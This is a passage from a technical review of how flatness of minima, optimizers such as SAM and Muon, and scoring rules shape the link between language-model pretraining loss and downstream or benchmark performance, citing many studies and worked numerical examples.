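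The proof assumes that training starts at a minimum and draws fresh text at every step. It also assumes that the network is large enough to have many different minima, that the loss is smooth, and that the minima form a smooth connected surface, with the loss flat only in directions along that surface.

Researchers have long studied flat minima in classification, where they often go with better accuracy on new examples of the same task. Here, all the minima predict new text equally well, so any benefit from flatness must come from features that suit other tasks. The drift equation has no term for such features.

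### Measurements of flatness

The evidence for that benefit comes from the models trained on artificial text. The full Hessian of a network with 235 million weights has about 5 × 10¹⁶ entries, so the researchers estimated its trace from random samples, using a method inspired by the Bartlett identity. On the grammar text, the ordinarily trained model had a trace of 8.01 and an accuracy of 55.7 per cent on task C, which asks for the grammatical category of a short stretch of symbols. The adversarially trained model had a trace of 19.34 and an accuracy of 50.2 per cent.

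The trace also fell, and accuracy rose, as training continued after the loss had converged. To compare networks of different sizes, the researchers treated each small network as a larger one containing several copies of its weights, which leaves its predictions unchanged. Among networks with almost the same loss on the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 in the smallest to 12.6 in the largest, and accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent. Their explanation is that a large architecture contains every smaller one as a special case, so its flattest minimum is at least as flat as that of any smaller one.

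Trace and accuracy moved together in all three comparisons, but each comparison changed something besides flatness. For instance, larger networks also give the linear probe longer vectors, and the adversarial objective directly targeted the features that the probe uses.

### The bracket language

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* proves a link between flatness and good features only for an artificial language of brackets. Each sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in any order, and the model has to fill in one hidden bracket. In "( ) ( ? ) )", the visible part has two opening and three closing brackets, so the hidden one must be an opening bracket. The downstream task is to find the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets in an arbitrary string.

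The network is a one-layer transformer. Its attention step averages the symbols and passes the result to a row of neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum, or zero if that sum is negative. Two neurons are enough to count brackets, with one active when most brackets are opening and the other when most are closing. The same two neurons solve the downstream task. Another solution uses many neurons with random weights, and sets the output weights so that the neurons' contributions add up to the right answer for every masked sentence. This amounts to memorising the sentences, and it doesn't carry over to other strings.

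Both solutions have zero loss, but the counting solution is flatter because only one of its neurons is active at a time. The memorising solution adds many positive and negative contributions that largely cancel, which makes it sensitive to small changes. For example, a 1 per cent increase in the first term changes the answer by 0.01 if a network computes 1 as 1 − 0, but by 0.5 if it computes 1 as 50 − 49.

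The theorem applies to sentences of at least six symbols. If the solution with the smallest trace is given a new output layer fitted to n labelled strings, the resulting model makes no errors on the downstream task with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Ten strings are enough for a probability of 99.9 per cent.

The proof of this result assumes that training selects the flattest solution, and the drift equation does not justify that assumption here. The visible brackets determine the hidden one completely, so the entropy floor is zero, and the noise that drives the drift vanishes at the minimum. The two theorems show that noise leads to flat minima when text is unpredictable, and that flat minima have good features in one language where the hidden symbol is perfectly predictable.

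### Adam, real text and rescaled weights

The drift theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent, which hardly anyone uses to train language models. Even the models in the flatness measurements were trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to practice by analysing gradient descent with a fixed matrix that rescales steps differently in different directions. Adam also rescales its steps, but its scaling changes during training.

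Zhou and colleagues found a trade-off between depth and flatness that depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. A higher ratio adds noise, which leads to wider but shallower basins. To test this, they trained models of 93 and 170 million weights with AdamW on at least ten times the usual amount of text for their size. The curvature was very high at the start and then fell quickly. Later in training, batches of 0.49 million tokens produced a wider basin than batches of 7.8 million. So noise seems to lead to flatter regions under AdamW, but one drawback is a higher loss. The researchers wanted better training settings and did not set out to study transfer.

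The drift theorem also applies only at the entropy floor, which no model reaches on natural text. Away from the floor, the covariance of the noise doesn't equal the Hessian. The gradient of the loss also moves the weights in proportion to η at each step, while the drift is proportional to η², so the drift may be too slow to matter.

Another objection is that flatness can change without affecting the model's predictions or how well a linear probe does. In the two-weight example, suppose the representation is a times the input, and z is b times the representation. Moving from a = b = 1.48 to a = 4 and b = 0.55 multiplies the representation by 2.7 and leaves all predictions the same. The trace rises by a factor of 3.7, but a linear probe does as well as before. The noise moves these weights towards a flatter point, but this brings no downstream benefit.

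The measure that Munn and Wei (2025) propose in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* has the same weakness. They reply that common networks contain normalization layers or use weight decay, which prevent such free rescaling. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because two training recipes with different weight decay may still end up with different weight scales. Flatness is more reliable for comparing models of the same design trained with the same weight decay. Weight scale also matters more for fine-tuning than for linear probes, because fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights.

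### A test on larger models

If flatness matters in practice, making a model flatter on purpose should improve it downstream. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by studying how much of its pretraining a model loses during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ from a point where the slope of the loss is nearly zero, then

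increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. For the same distance, half the curvature means half the forgetting.

Their main tool was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the slope there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from narrow valleys in the loss but needs about twice the computation. They pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, with SAM or with AdamW, and fine-tuned them on five datasets. For a fair comparison, they compared forgetting between models that had learned the new data equally well.

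When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned the 60-million-weight models on program code, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 nats for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. The SAM models still forgot less when compared with AdamW checkpoints that had the same pretraining loss. Watts and colleagues made this comparison because the SAM models had similar or slightly worse loss before fine-tuning, which could mean that SAM merely acts like early stopping. This comparison is the closest test of the idea on natural text, because it changes flatness deliberately and holds the loss fixed.

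Two simpler changes, raising the peak learning rate and shortening the final phase in which the learning rate falls, had similar effects. Pretraining loss was lowest when this phase took up 20 per cent of training, but results after fine-tuning were best at 5 per cent, the shortest length tested. High learning rates are thought to limit curvature because training becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds about 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

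Watts and colleagues then took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or the standard recipe. Average benchmark scores were almost the same, at 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without it. After fine-tuning, the SAM version had lost 31 per cent less on one mathematical dataset, 22 per cent less on another and 35 per cent less on a dataset of instructions. It had no advantage on a dataset about music, and they do not know why.

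SAM models kept more of what they had already learned, but this does not mean that their features suit new tasks better, which is the outcome in the drift argument. Under AdamW, the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rose steadily as the models trained on more tokens, which casts some doubt on the idea that ordinary training drifts towards flatter minima. The rise may be because the learning rate fell towards the end of those runs, which reduces the noise and permits sharper minima. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the start, and they measured curvature in other directions. Either way, noise alone does not seem to keep a standard run in flat minima.

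*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints, partly because averages tend to lie in flatter regions of the loss landscape, and reports that the averaged model is consistently stronger than any single checkpoint.

### Muon and Adam

Muon is a newer training algorithm that several developers use for large models. It splits the gradient of each weight matrix into independent directions and takes a step of equal size in each. If the gradient is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in another, plain gradient descent moves a hundred times further in the first, while Muon moves equally far in both. Adam also evens out the steps, but for each weight separately.

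In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 124 and 354 million weights with each algorithm, then fine-tuned all of them with Adam on three sets of instructions. The models pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity on every set. Their representations also spread information over more directions, as measured by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors substantially uses. Averaged over the layers of the smaller model, the effective rank was 16.0 for Muon and 11.1 for Adam.

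However, they matched the amount of training rather than the loss, and Muon usually reaches a lower loss on the same text. In *IMU-1* (2026), for example, switching from AdamW to a variant of Muon reduced the training loss from 3.250 to 3.156. A model with a lower pretraining loss would be expected to fine-tune better anyway, so the comparison does not isolate the optimizer's effect.

Ruan and colleagues compare Muon and Adam at equal loss in a theorem about a one-layer classifier. The classes come in groups (several breeds of dog, for example), and each input has one component that identifies the group and another that identifies the class. When the two algorithms first reach the same loss, Muon has a larger average margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, as well as a higher effective rank. Each input has one correct class and the loss can fall to zero, so the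 two classifiers have the same average loss but different predictions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover language models whose predictions are nearly the same.

Fine-tuning results also depend on the fine-tuning algorithm. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that switching to Muon to fine-tune models pretrained with Adam made them worse, and that stronger updates did more damage. LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to small changes, reduced the damage. So which of two models with equal loss does better may depend on the algorithm used to fine-tune them. The matched-loss experiments with SAM and AdamW provide stronger evidence on how algorithms compare at equal loss on natural text than anything yet available on Muon.

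### Free energy

Flatness describes how the pretraining loss changes near a checkpoint, but a developer wants to know whether there are good weights for the downstream task nearby. Munn and Wei define a quantity that measures this directly. For a checkpoint w\* and m labelled examples, the downstream free energy is

F = −log ∫ exp(−m K(w)) φ(w) dw,

where K(w) is the excess loss on the downstream task and φ(w) is a prior probability for the weights. The integral covers a small neighbourhood of w\*. It is large, and F is small, if many nearby settings do well on the task. For large m,

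F ≈ m K\* + λ log m,

where K\* is the lowest downstream excess loss in the neighbourhood and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. If K curves upwards in k directions and is flat in all the others, λ is k/2. In that simple case λ depends on the number of curved directions and not on how steep they are, so rescaling the weights does not change it.

The formula trades fit against the complexity of the neighbourhood, and low complexity matters most when labelled data are scarce. Suppose checkpoint A has K\* = 0.01 and λ = 20, and checkpoint B has K\* = 0.03 and λ = 10. With 1,000 examples, F is about 148 for A and 99 for B, so B is better even though its best nearby loss is three times as high. With 10,000 examples, F is about 284 for A and 392 for B, so A is better.

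Computing F requires data from the downstream task, which a developer may not have during pretraining. Munn and Wei therefore define a pretraining free energy the same way, using pretraining data. They prove that it limits the downstream free energy under certain conditions on how the two kinds of data differ. In their experiments, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, all of which lower the pretraining free energy, led to better accuracy after transfer. The pretraining free energy also correlated more strongly with that accuracy than the other pretraining measures they tried.

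The theory treats checkpoints as local minima of the loss, which is close to the saturation assumption and equally doubtful for large language models. The fine-tuning in this work trains the last layer normally but changes the other layers very little. Post-training of current models often changes the weights more, in which case the region around the checkpoint may matter less.

### Solution density

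Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, estimate how many good weights lie nearby by guessing. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.001 to every weight and test the result on a task. The solution density is the probability that the score improves by at least a margin r:

δ(r) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + r],

where s is the score and ε the noise. Among the openly available Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, density rose steadily with size. Most of the improved versions were specialists that did better on one task and worse on others. Gan and Isola call the surroundings of a large model a thicket of experts.

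Density is nearly the opposite of flatness, because a random change to the weights that leaves every prediction the same can't improve a score. Density also depends on how much the model can still improve. When Gan and Isola trained a small network only on straight lines and tested it on a straight line, no nearby weight settings did better because the network was already almost perfect. When they trained on several shapes, including waves and steps, many nearby settings continued the line well.

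To use this, they made up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of examples, and combined the answers of those 50 by vote. This did about as well as standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation, but answering a question takes 50 times as much computation.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without changing any weights. They drew one random number for each word of the vocabulary, added these numbers to the logits at every step, and otherwise used the same selection and voting. They also tried drawing 50 random answers from the original model and taking the most common one. The accuracies (in per cent) are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct:

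| Task | Original model | Noise in the weights | Noise in the logits | Random answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

The logit version used only a fifth as many noisy copies as the weight version. On this model, variety and voting account for most of the gain, and a thicket of experts is not needed to explain it. Selecting the best copies mattered more on weaker models. Dufour and colleagues accept that there may still be useful structure near the weights.

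Their objection applies more directly to the voting results than to the density measure. But small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits, so a high density may partly reflect how often a random shift corrects a habit such as formatting answers badly. Gan and Isola themselves attribute part of their gains to formatting. They also measured how density grows with model size in models that had already been instruction-tuned, and models of different sizes have different losses. Their results therefore don't show whether density can distinguish two pretrained models with equal loss.

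Developers can also test a checkpoint's potential by running a small amount of post-training on it. *No Second Run* (2026) does this for a model with 30 billion weights and finds that scores before post-training do not fully predict how much a checkpoint will gain from it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) instead uses small tests of generalisation, on which a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens did better than one at 4.9 trillion. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 per cent.

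## From lower loss to higher benchmark accuracy

The scoring rule is the last step between pretraining loss and a published score. A model's probabilities change gradually as its loss falls, but most benchmarks count each answer as either right or wrong. As loss falls steadily, a score can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. On some questions, a model with a lower loss gives a worse answer.

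### Answers that must be right in every token

Suppose a benchmark asks for a ten-token answer and gives no credit if any token is wrong. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Average wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
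| 0.50 | 0.693 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% |

The largest fall in loss, from 0.693 to 0.223, raises the score by 11 points. The next fall is a quarter as large but raises it by 24 points. Someone who looked only at the last column would see a skill appear suddenly, although the number of wrong tokens had been falling all along.

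In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this effect explains many reported emergent abilities, which are skills that small models seem to lack and larger models of the same family suddenly show. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if all four or five digits were correct, scores jumped with size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. More questions help because a model whose true accuracy is 0.1 per cent will usually score zero on a test of 100.

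Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both mark answers as either right or wrong. This figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use those rules, since common rules would account for many of these abilities in any case. The paper does not claim that every emergent ability is an artefact of scoring.

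The independence assumption is only approximate, but for a single question we can do without it. Let ℓ be the total loss on the correct answer, which is the sum of the losses on its tokens, each predicted from the question and the correct tokens before it. A model that draws each token at random according to its own probabilities writes that answer with probability exactly e^(−ℓ). Because the exponential function is convex, it follows that

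average accuracy ≥ e^(−average ℓ).

Accuracy depends on how the loss is spread over the questions as well as on its average. A model with a total loss of 2.2 nats on every answer gets 11 per cent of them right. A model with a loss of zero on half of the answers and 4.4 on the other half has the same average loss but gets about 51 per cent right. Two models with the same average loss, even on the benchmark's own answers, can therefore have very different scores.

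Many tests have the model choose its most probable token at every step instead of sampling. If the correct token has a probability of 0.6 at each of ten steps, sampling produces a perfect answer only 0.6 per cent of the time, while choosing the most probable token always produces one. Scores on these tests depend on whether the correct token ranks first, not on the size of its lead.

### Multiple choice

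The ranking matters in the same way for multiple-choice questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) breaks the scoring into steps. The tester takes the probability the model gives each option as a continuation of the question, divides it by the total for all the options, and counts the question as correct if the right option has the largest share.

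Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. If the right option has a probability of 0.4, the model answers correctly when each of three wrong options has 0.2, but incorrectly when one of them has 0.6. A correct answer can even become wrong as the loss on the right option falls. Suppose the right option's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.40, which lowers its loss from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, while the strongest wrong option's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The model then switches from the right option to the wrong one.

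Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of openly available models on a range of multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the models' results on each question followed training computation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, the log probability of the right option had a rank correlation above 0.75 with computation on about 90 per cent of the questions. When they divided the probability of the right option by the total for all the options, only about 40 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the share was lower still for accuracy.

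The last drop occurs partly because each answer is scored as either right or wrong. If a family has eight checkpoints and a question changes from wrong to right at the eighth, the rank correlation is only 0.58, even though accuracy never fell from one checkpoint to the next. This does not explain the earlier drop, from 90 to 40 per cent, because the right option's share is a continuous number. That drop occurs because the probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale, and they can vary by orders of magnitude between questions on which the right option has the same probability. The Brier score, a continuous measure based on squared errors in the options' shares, did not restore the relation.

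A benchmark score rises smoothly as loss falls if the model starts answering the questions correctly at widely different losses, and it jumps if the model starts answering most of them correctly at about the same loss. The shape of the curve of score against loss therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

### Averages over many tasks

Researchers have looked for a simple relation between loss and benchmark scores since at least 2022, when Xia and colleagues claimed that perplexity strongly predicts a model's performance on prompts that contain a few solved examples. According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, their evidence covered only the OPT models and part of BIG-Bench.

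*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) makes a similar claim in terms of compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a coding program can store a token to which the model gives probability q in about log₂(1/q) bits. A loss of 2.0 nats per token corresponds to about 2.9 bits per token. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) lists this work among several studies that found downstream performance to be roughly linear in a simple transformation of the loss.

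Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested the idea on 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion weights, trained on three collections of web text. They fitted the curve

average error = a − b·e^(−cL),

where L is the loss on held-out web text and a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each training collection. The error is the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tasks. They also fitted a law that predicts the loss from the numbers of weights and tokens, so the two together forecast the error of a model nobody has trained yet.

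Using runs that took a twentieth of the computation, they forecast the average error of a model with 6.9 billion weights. For the three training collections, the forecasts were off by 0.05, 0.14 and 2.94 per cent of the true value. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likely ending to an everyday scene, they were off by 26, 80 and 82 per cent. If a model's true error rate were 40 per cent, a forecast that was off by 80 per cent would be either 72 or 8 per cent.

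Averaging helps because forecasts that are too high on some tasks cancel those that are too low on others. But the 0.05 per cent figure overstates the method's precision. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the fit, the same forecast's error rose to 10.6 per cent.

The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues began with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million weights scored at least 10 points above chance. This excludes tasks on which models start to improve only at a larger scale, which are the ones developers would most like to forecast. They report that adding tasks such as MMLU, on which their models were close to guessing, does not invalidate the results. But an average that includes such tasks doesn't show when models will start to improve on any of them.

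### Predicting accuracy from the training budget

One can also leave out the loss and predict the score directly from the amount of computation. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a law with two constants for each benchmark:

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the accuracy and C the computation used in training. On multiple-choice tests, they first correct for guessing by replacing Q with (Q − Q₀)/(1 − Q₀), where Q₀ is the score of tiny, almost untrained models. With four options and a Q₀ of 25 per cent, a score of 62.5 per cent becomes 0.5.

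The law gives an S-shaped curve, in which the gain from each tenfold increase in budget first grows and then shrinks. If α is 0.3 and a model reaches 50 per cent accuracy with some budget, the predicted accuracy is 6 per cent with a hundredth of that budget, 25 per cent with a tenth, 71 per cent with ten times as much and 84 per cent with a hundred times as much.

The same formula follows from the earlier calculation for exact answers. If the total loss on an answer falls towards zero as a power of the budget, ℓ = A/C^α, then an accuracy of e^(−ℓ) gives −log Q = A/C^α. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted the data and do not offer a mechanism. The derivation also shows that the law assumes the loss on the answers has no floor above zero, so a large enough model would get everything right. Krajewski and colleagues describe an extension for benchmarks where ambiguous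 or mislabelled questions make that impossible.

They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion weights on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and worked mathematics, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the law to the smaller runs and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times the budget. The forecasts were off by 2.0 points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula, with several additional constants, was off by 2.5 points on average but did better on six of the 12 benchmarks. The simple law's main advantage is that it does about as well with fewer constants.

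In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues used the more common two-stage method. They forecast the model's loss on the benchmark answers from the budget, then converted that loss into accuracy with either a straight line or a logistic curve. The average error was 4.4 points with the straight line and 4.7 with the logistic curve, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. They attribute the difference to the second stage amplifying errors from the first.

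Within the range of the runs, loss was still a good indicator of accuracy. A logistic curve based on the loss explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy, as did curves based on the log probability of the answer or the Brier score. But these fits are weaker evidence for loss than they seem, because the runs used the same training recipe and differed mainly in budget. Any two quantities that improve steadily with the budget will be closely correlated. These runs can't show whether a model with lower loss for another reason, such as a different design, would also score higher.

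A second version of the law replaces the budget with the numbers of weights N and tokens D:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

The law's predictions were off by 1.8 points on average for the largest runs, which were excluded from the fit. An extension of the law covers repeated attempts at programming problems. The pass rate rises with the number of attempts, and extra attempts help more when the model has had more training.

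The law holds only under some conditions. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on general web text, the curves had the same shape on eight benchmarks, but the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. The law's constants therefore depend on the training data, as do the curves that relate loss on one text to loss on another. Forecasts were reliable only once the small runs exceeded a certain training budget, which varied by task.

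### Loss thresholds and sudden gains

The scoring rule does not seem to explain every jump in a benchmark score, because some continuous measures also start to improve only once the loss is low enough. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tests two of the four benchmarks whose scores stay at chance until the loss falls to about 2.2, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. It measures the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, and finds that this probability also begins to improve only below that threshold.

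The Brier score, for which lower is better, did start to fall earlier, but this can happen without any gain in knowledge. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that is certain of a randomly chosen option scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident while still knowing none of the answers. The models above the threshold never did better than 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that jumps in the multiple-choice results of LaMDA, a Google model, disappeared under a continuous measure, so some of that gradual improvement may have come from lower confidence in wrong answers rather than from knowledge.

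The evidence is weaker for the other two benchmarks with a threshold, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it, because the test with continuous measures did not include them. Both require an exact final answer after several steps of working, so the ten-token calculation could still explain why their scores stayed flat.

The same experiments provide some of the best evidence that loss, rather than size, determines the score, because varying weights and text separately tests the role of loss better than increasing both together. The researchers trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion weights, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Models with equal loss again had about equal scores, whether they had reached that loss through more weights or more text. Results for four sizes of LLaMA, read from published graphs, also lay mostly on one curve, except those from early in the largest model's training.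 The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer.

Other evidence suggests that some jumps are real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as the model changes. Even so, when models trained to add numbers differed only in their random initialization, their results on longer sums still fell into separate clusters. Random initialization can therefore determine whether a model acquires the skill, and a curve based on size alone can't predict this.

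The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that discontinuities remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic and the periodic table. It also criticises the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total gain by the square root of the median squared step. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, the median step is 10, and the result is 85/10 = 8.5. This is below their cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

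### How often a task follows a predictable trend

An average over tasks can be predictable even if most of the tasks are not. Lourie and colleagues went back to all 46 tasks in the data of Gadre and colleagues and plotted each one's score against the pretraining loss. They then sorted the plots into six types:

- **Predictable:** scores improve smoothly and lie close to a straight line once the loss has been transformed, for example by taking its exponential.
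- **Inverse:** scores get worse as the loss falls.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores rise and then fall, or the reverse.
- **Noisy:** scores improve but scatter widely.
- **Trendless:** there is no clear relation.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stay flat and then rise steeply, as an S-shaped curve does.

Eighteen of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, were predictable. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for the types, so another researcher might classify the tasks differently. The figure also depends on the models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion weights. A task can look trendless because it is too hard for every model in the sample. A breakthrough curve may also follow a regular formula, since that of Krajewski and colleagues is S-shaped. Such a curve is hard to use because small models on its flat part give little information about where the rise will begin. The 39 per cent is best read as the share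 of these tasks that a straight line fitted to runs of this size could have forecast.

Inverse scaling is the most serious problem for the ranking claim, which holds that the model with the lower loss does better on the task. It can happen when a task rewards an answer that is unusual in ordinary text. Suppose a test asks a model to repeat a proverb with a different last word. Writers nearly always use the familiar ending, so a model that predicts text better will give that ending more probability and may get more of these questions wrong. Even a model at the entropy floor could fail, because it would reproduce how people usually write.

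Lourie and colleagues then tested whether trends survive small changes in the set-up, starting with the text used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another web collection, lay on the same curve when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer programs, the C4 models seemed far better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models had the advantage when the loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models had it when the loss was measured on programs. For each benchmark, the models and their scores stayed the same, and only the loss values changed.

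The second comparison used models from another research project, which had trained on some of the same collections and used ten of the same tasks. To put both projects on one axis, Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 of its checkpoints on C4. Three tasks showed clearly different trends:

| Task | Models of Gadre and colleagues | Models of the other project |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | Rises and falls | Clean trend |
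| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Visible trend | No trend |
| MMLU (examinations) | Upward trend | Upward trend of a different shape, with different noise |

The projects differed in model design, prompt wording, the number of solved examples and, for CommonsenseQA, the number of answer options. Having fewer options raises the score from guessing, which raises the bottom of the curve. For BoolQ, the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend, so its absence there isn't evidence about the task. Evaluation software can also contain errors. One version used by the first project had the wrong answers for a benchmark on social situations, and Lourie and colleagues left that benchmark out.

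These results are consistent with a real relation between loss and ability, but they show that the test can easily obscure it. A developer who wants to forecast a score has to check the trend for the particular task, prompt format and validation text, and can't rely on a curve from another paper.

### A confident model must be wrong somewhere

Loss can also fail as a guide when the test consists of long answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves this for a simple copying task. A transformer reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to reproduce the string, always choosing the more probable bit. Suppose it correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, giving each bit a probability of at least c, where c is more than one half. Then for every sufficiently large N, it miscopies some other string of N bits, even though its average loss on that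 string is at most log(1/c) plus an arbitrarily small amount. If c is 1, the loss on the miscopied strings approaches zero as N grows.

The proof relies on a continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. If two prompts have the same length, end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, a transformer gives nearly the same probabilities for the next symbol after both. The theorem requires the model's method of encoding positions to meet a condition that most current methods satisfy.

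Flipping any one bit of a long string that the model copies correctly hardly changes the model's probabilities if the string's length N is large enough. The model still gives every bit of the original string a probability above one half, so it writes out the original string, which is wrong at the flipped bit. The loss on the other bits is about the same as before. The loss at the flipped bit may be large, but it is bounded because the proof assumes that the software keeps every probability above some tiny minimum. Its contribution to the average loss is therefore negligible when N is large.

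The failure would still be visible in the total loss on the answer, though not in the average. By the formula for exact answers, if the model gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million, a randomly sampled answer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, however long the string. Averaging causes the same difficulty in training, because it also divides the correction from the one wrong bit by N.

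The researchers tested the effect on a small transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings got longer, each model's probabilities after the two prompts became more alike, and the two losses got closer. The probability of copying the zeros mostly stayed high, while the probability of writing the final one collapsed. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the answer too early.

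The theorem compares two strings for one model, whereas a developer usually compares two models. For that case, the paper looks at a question with two possible answers and a model that always has the same confidence c in its choice. If it is right a fraction a of the time, its loss is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

A model that is right half of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.714. A model with a confidence of 0.9 must be right more than 72 per cent of the time to have a lower loss, so one that is right 70 per cent of the time has a higher loss than a model that does no better than a coin toss. A less accurate model can also have a lower loss because it is more confident. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.551, while one that is right only 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.500. Choosing the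 model with the lower loss reliably gives the more accurate one here only if confidence and accuracy rise together.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained a transformer to detect whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, a property called parity, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so a lower loss almost always meant higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident.

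Parity on much longer strings is an extreme case. Transformers are known to generalise badly on it, so the checkpoints may have differed little in real ability, and small differences in accuracy could be partly chance. The contrast still fits the guarantee of Saunshi and colleagues, which does not cover texts that the training data could not contain, such as the 128-bit strings here.

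## What happens after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers tested most of the models behind these benchmark curves straight after pretraining, but few people use models in that state. A lower pretraining loss is useful only if the advantage survives post-training. The evidence that it does comes mainly from studies of models that differ greatly in size or pretraining length. Studies of similar models often find that pretraining loss is a poor predictor of performance after post-training, or that lower loss goes with worse performance.

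### Reinforcement learning in chess

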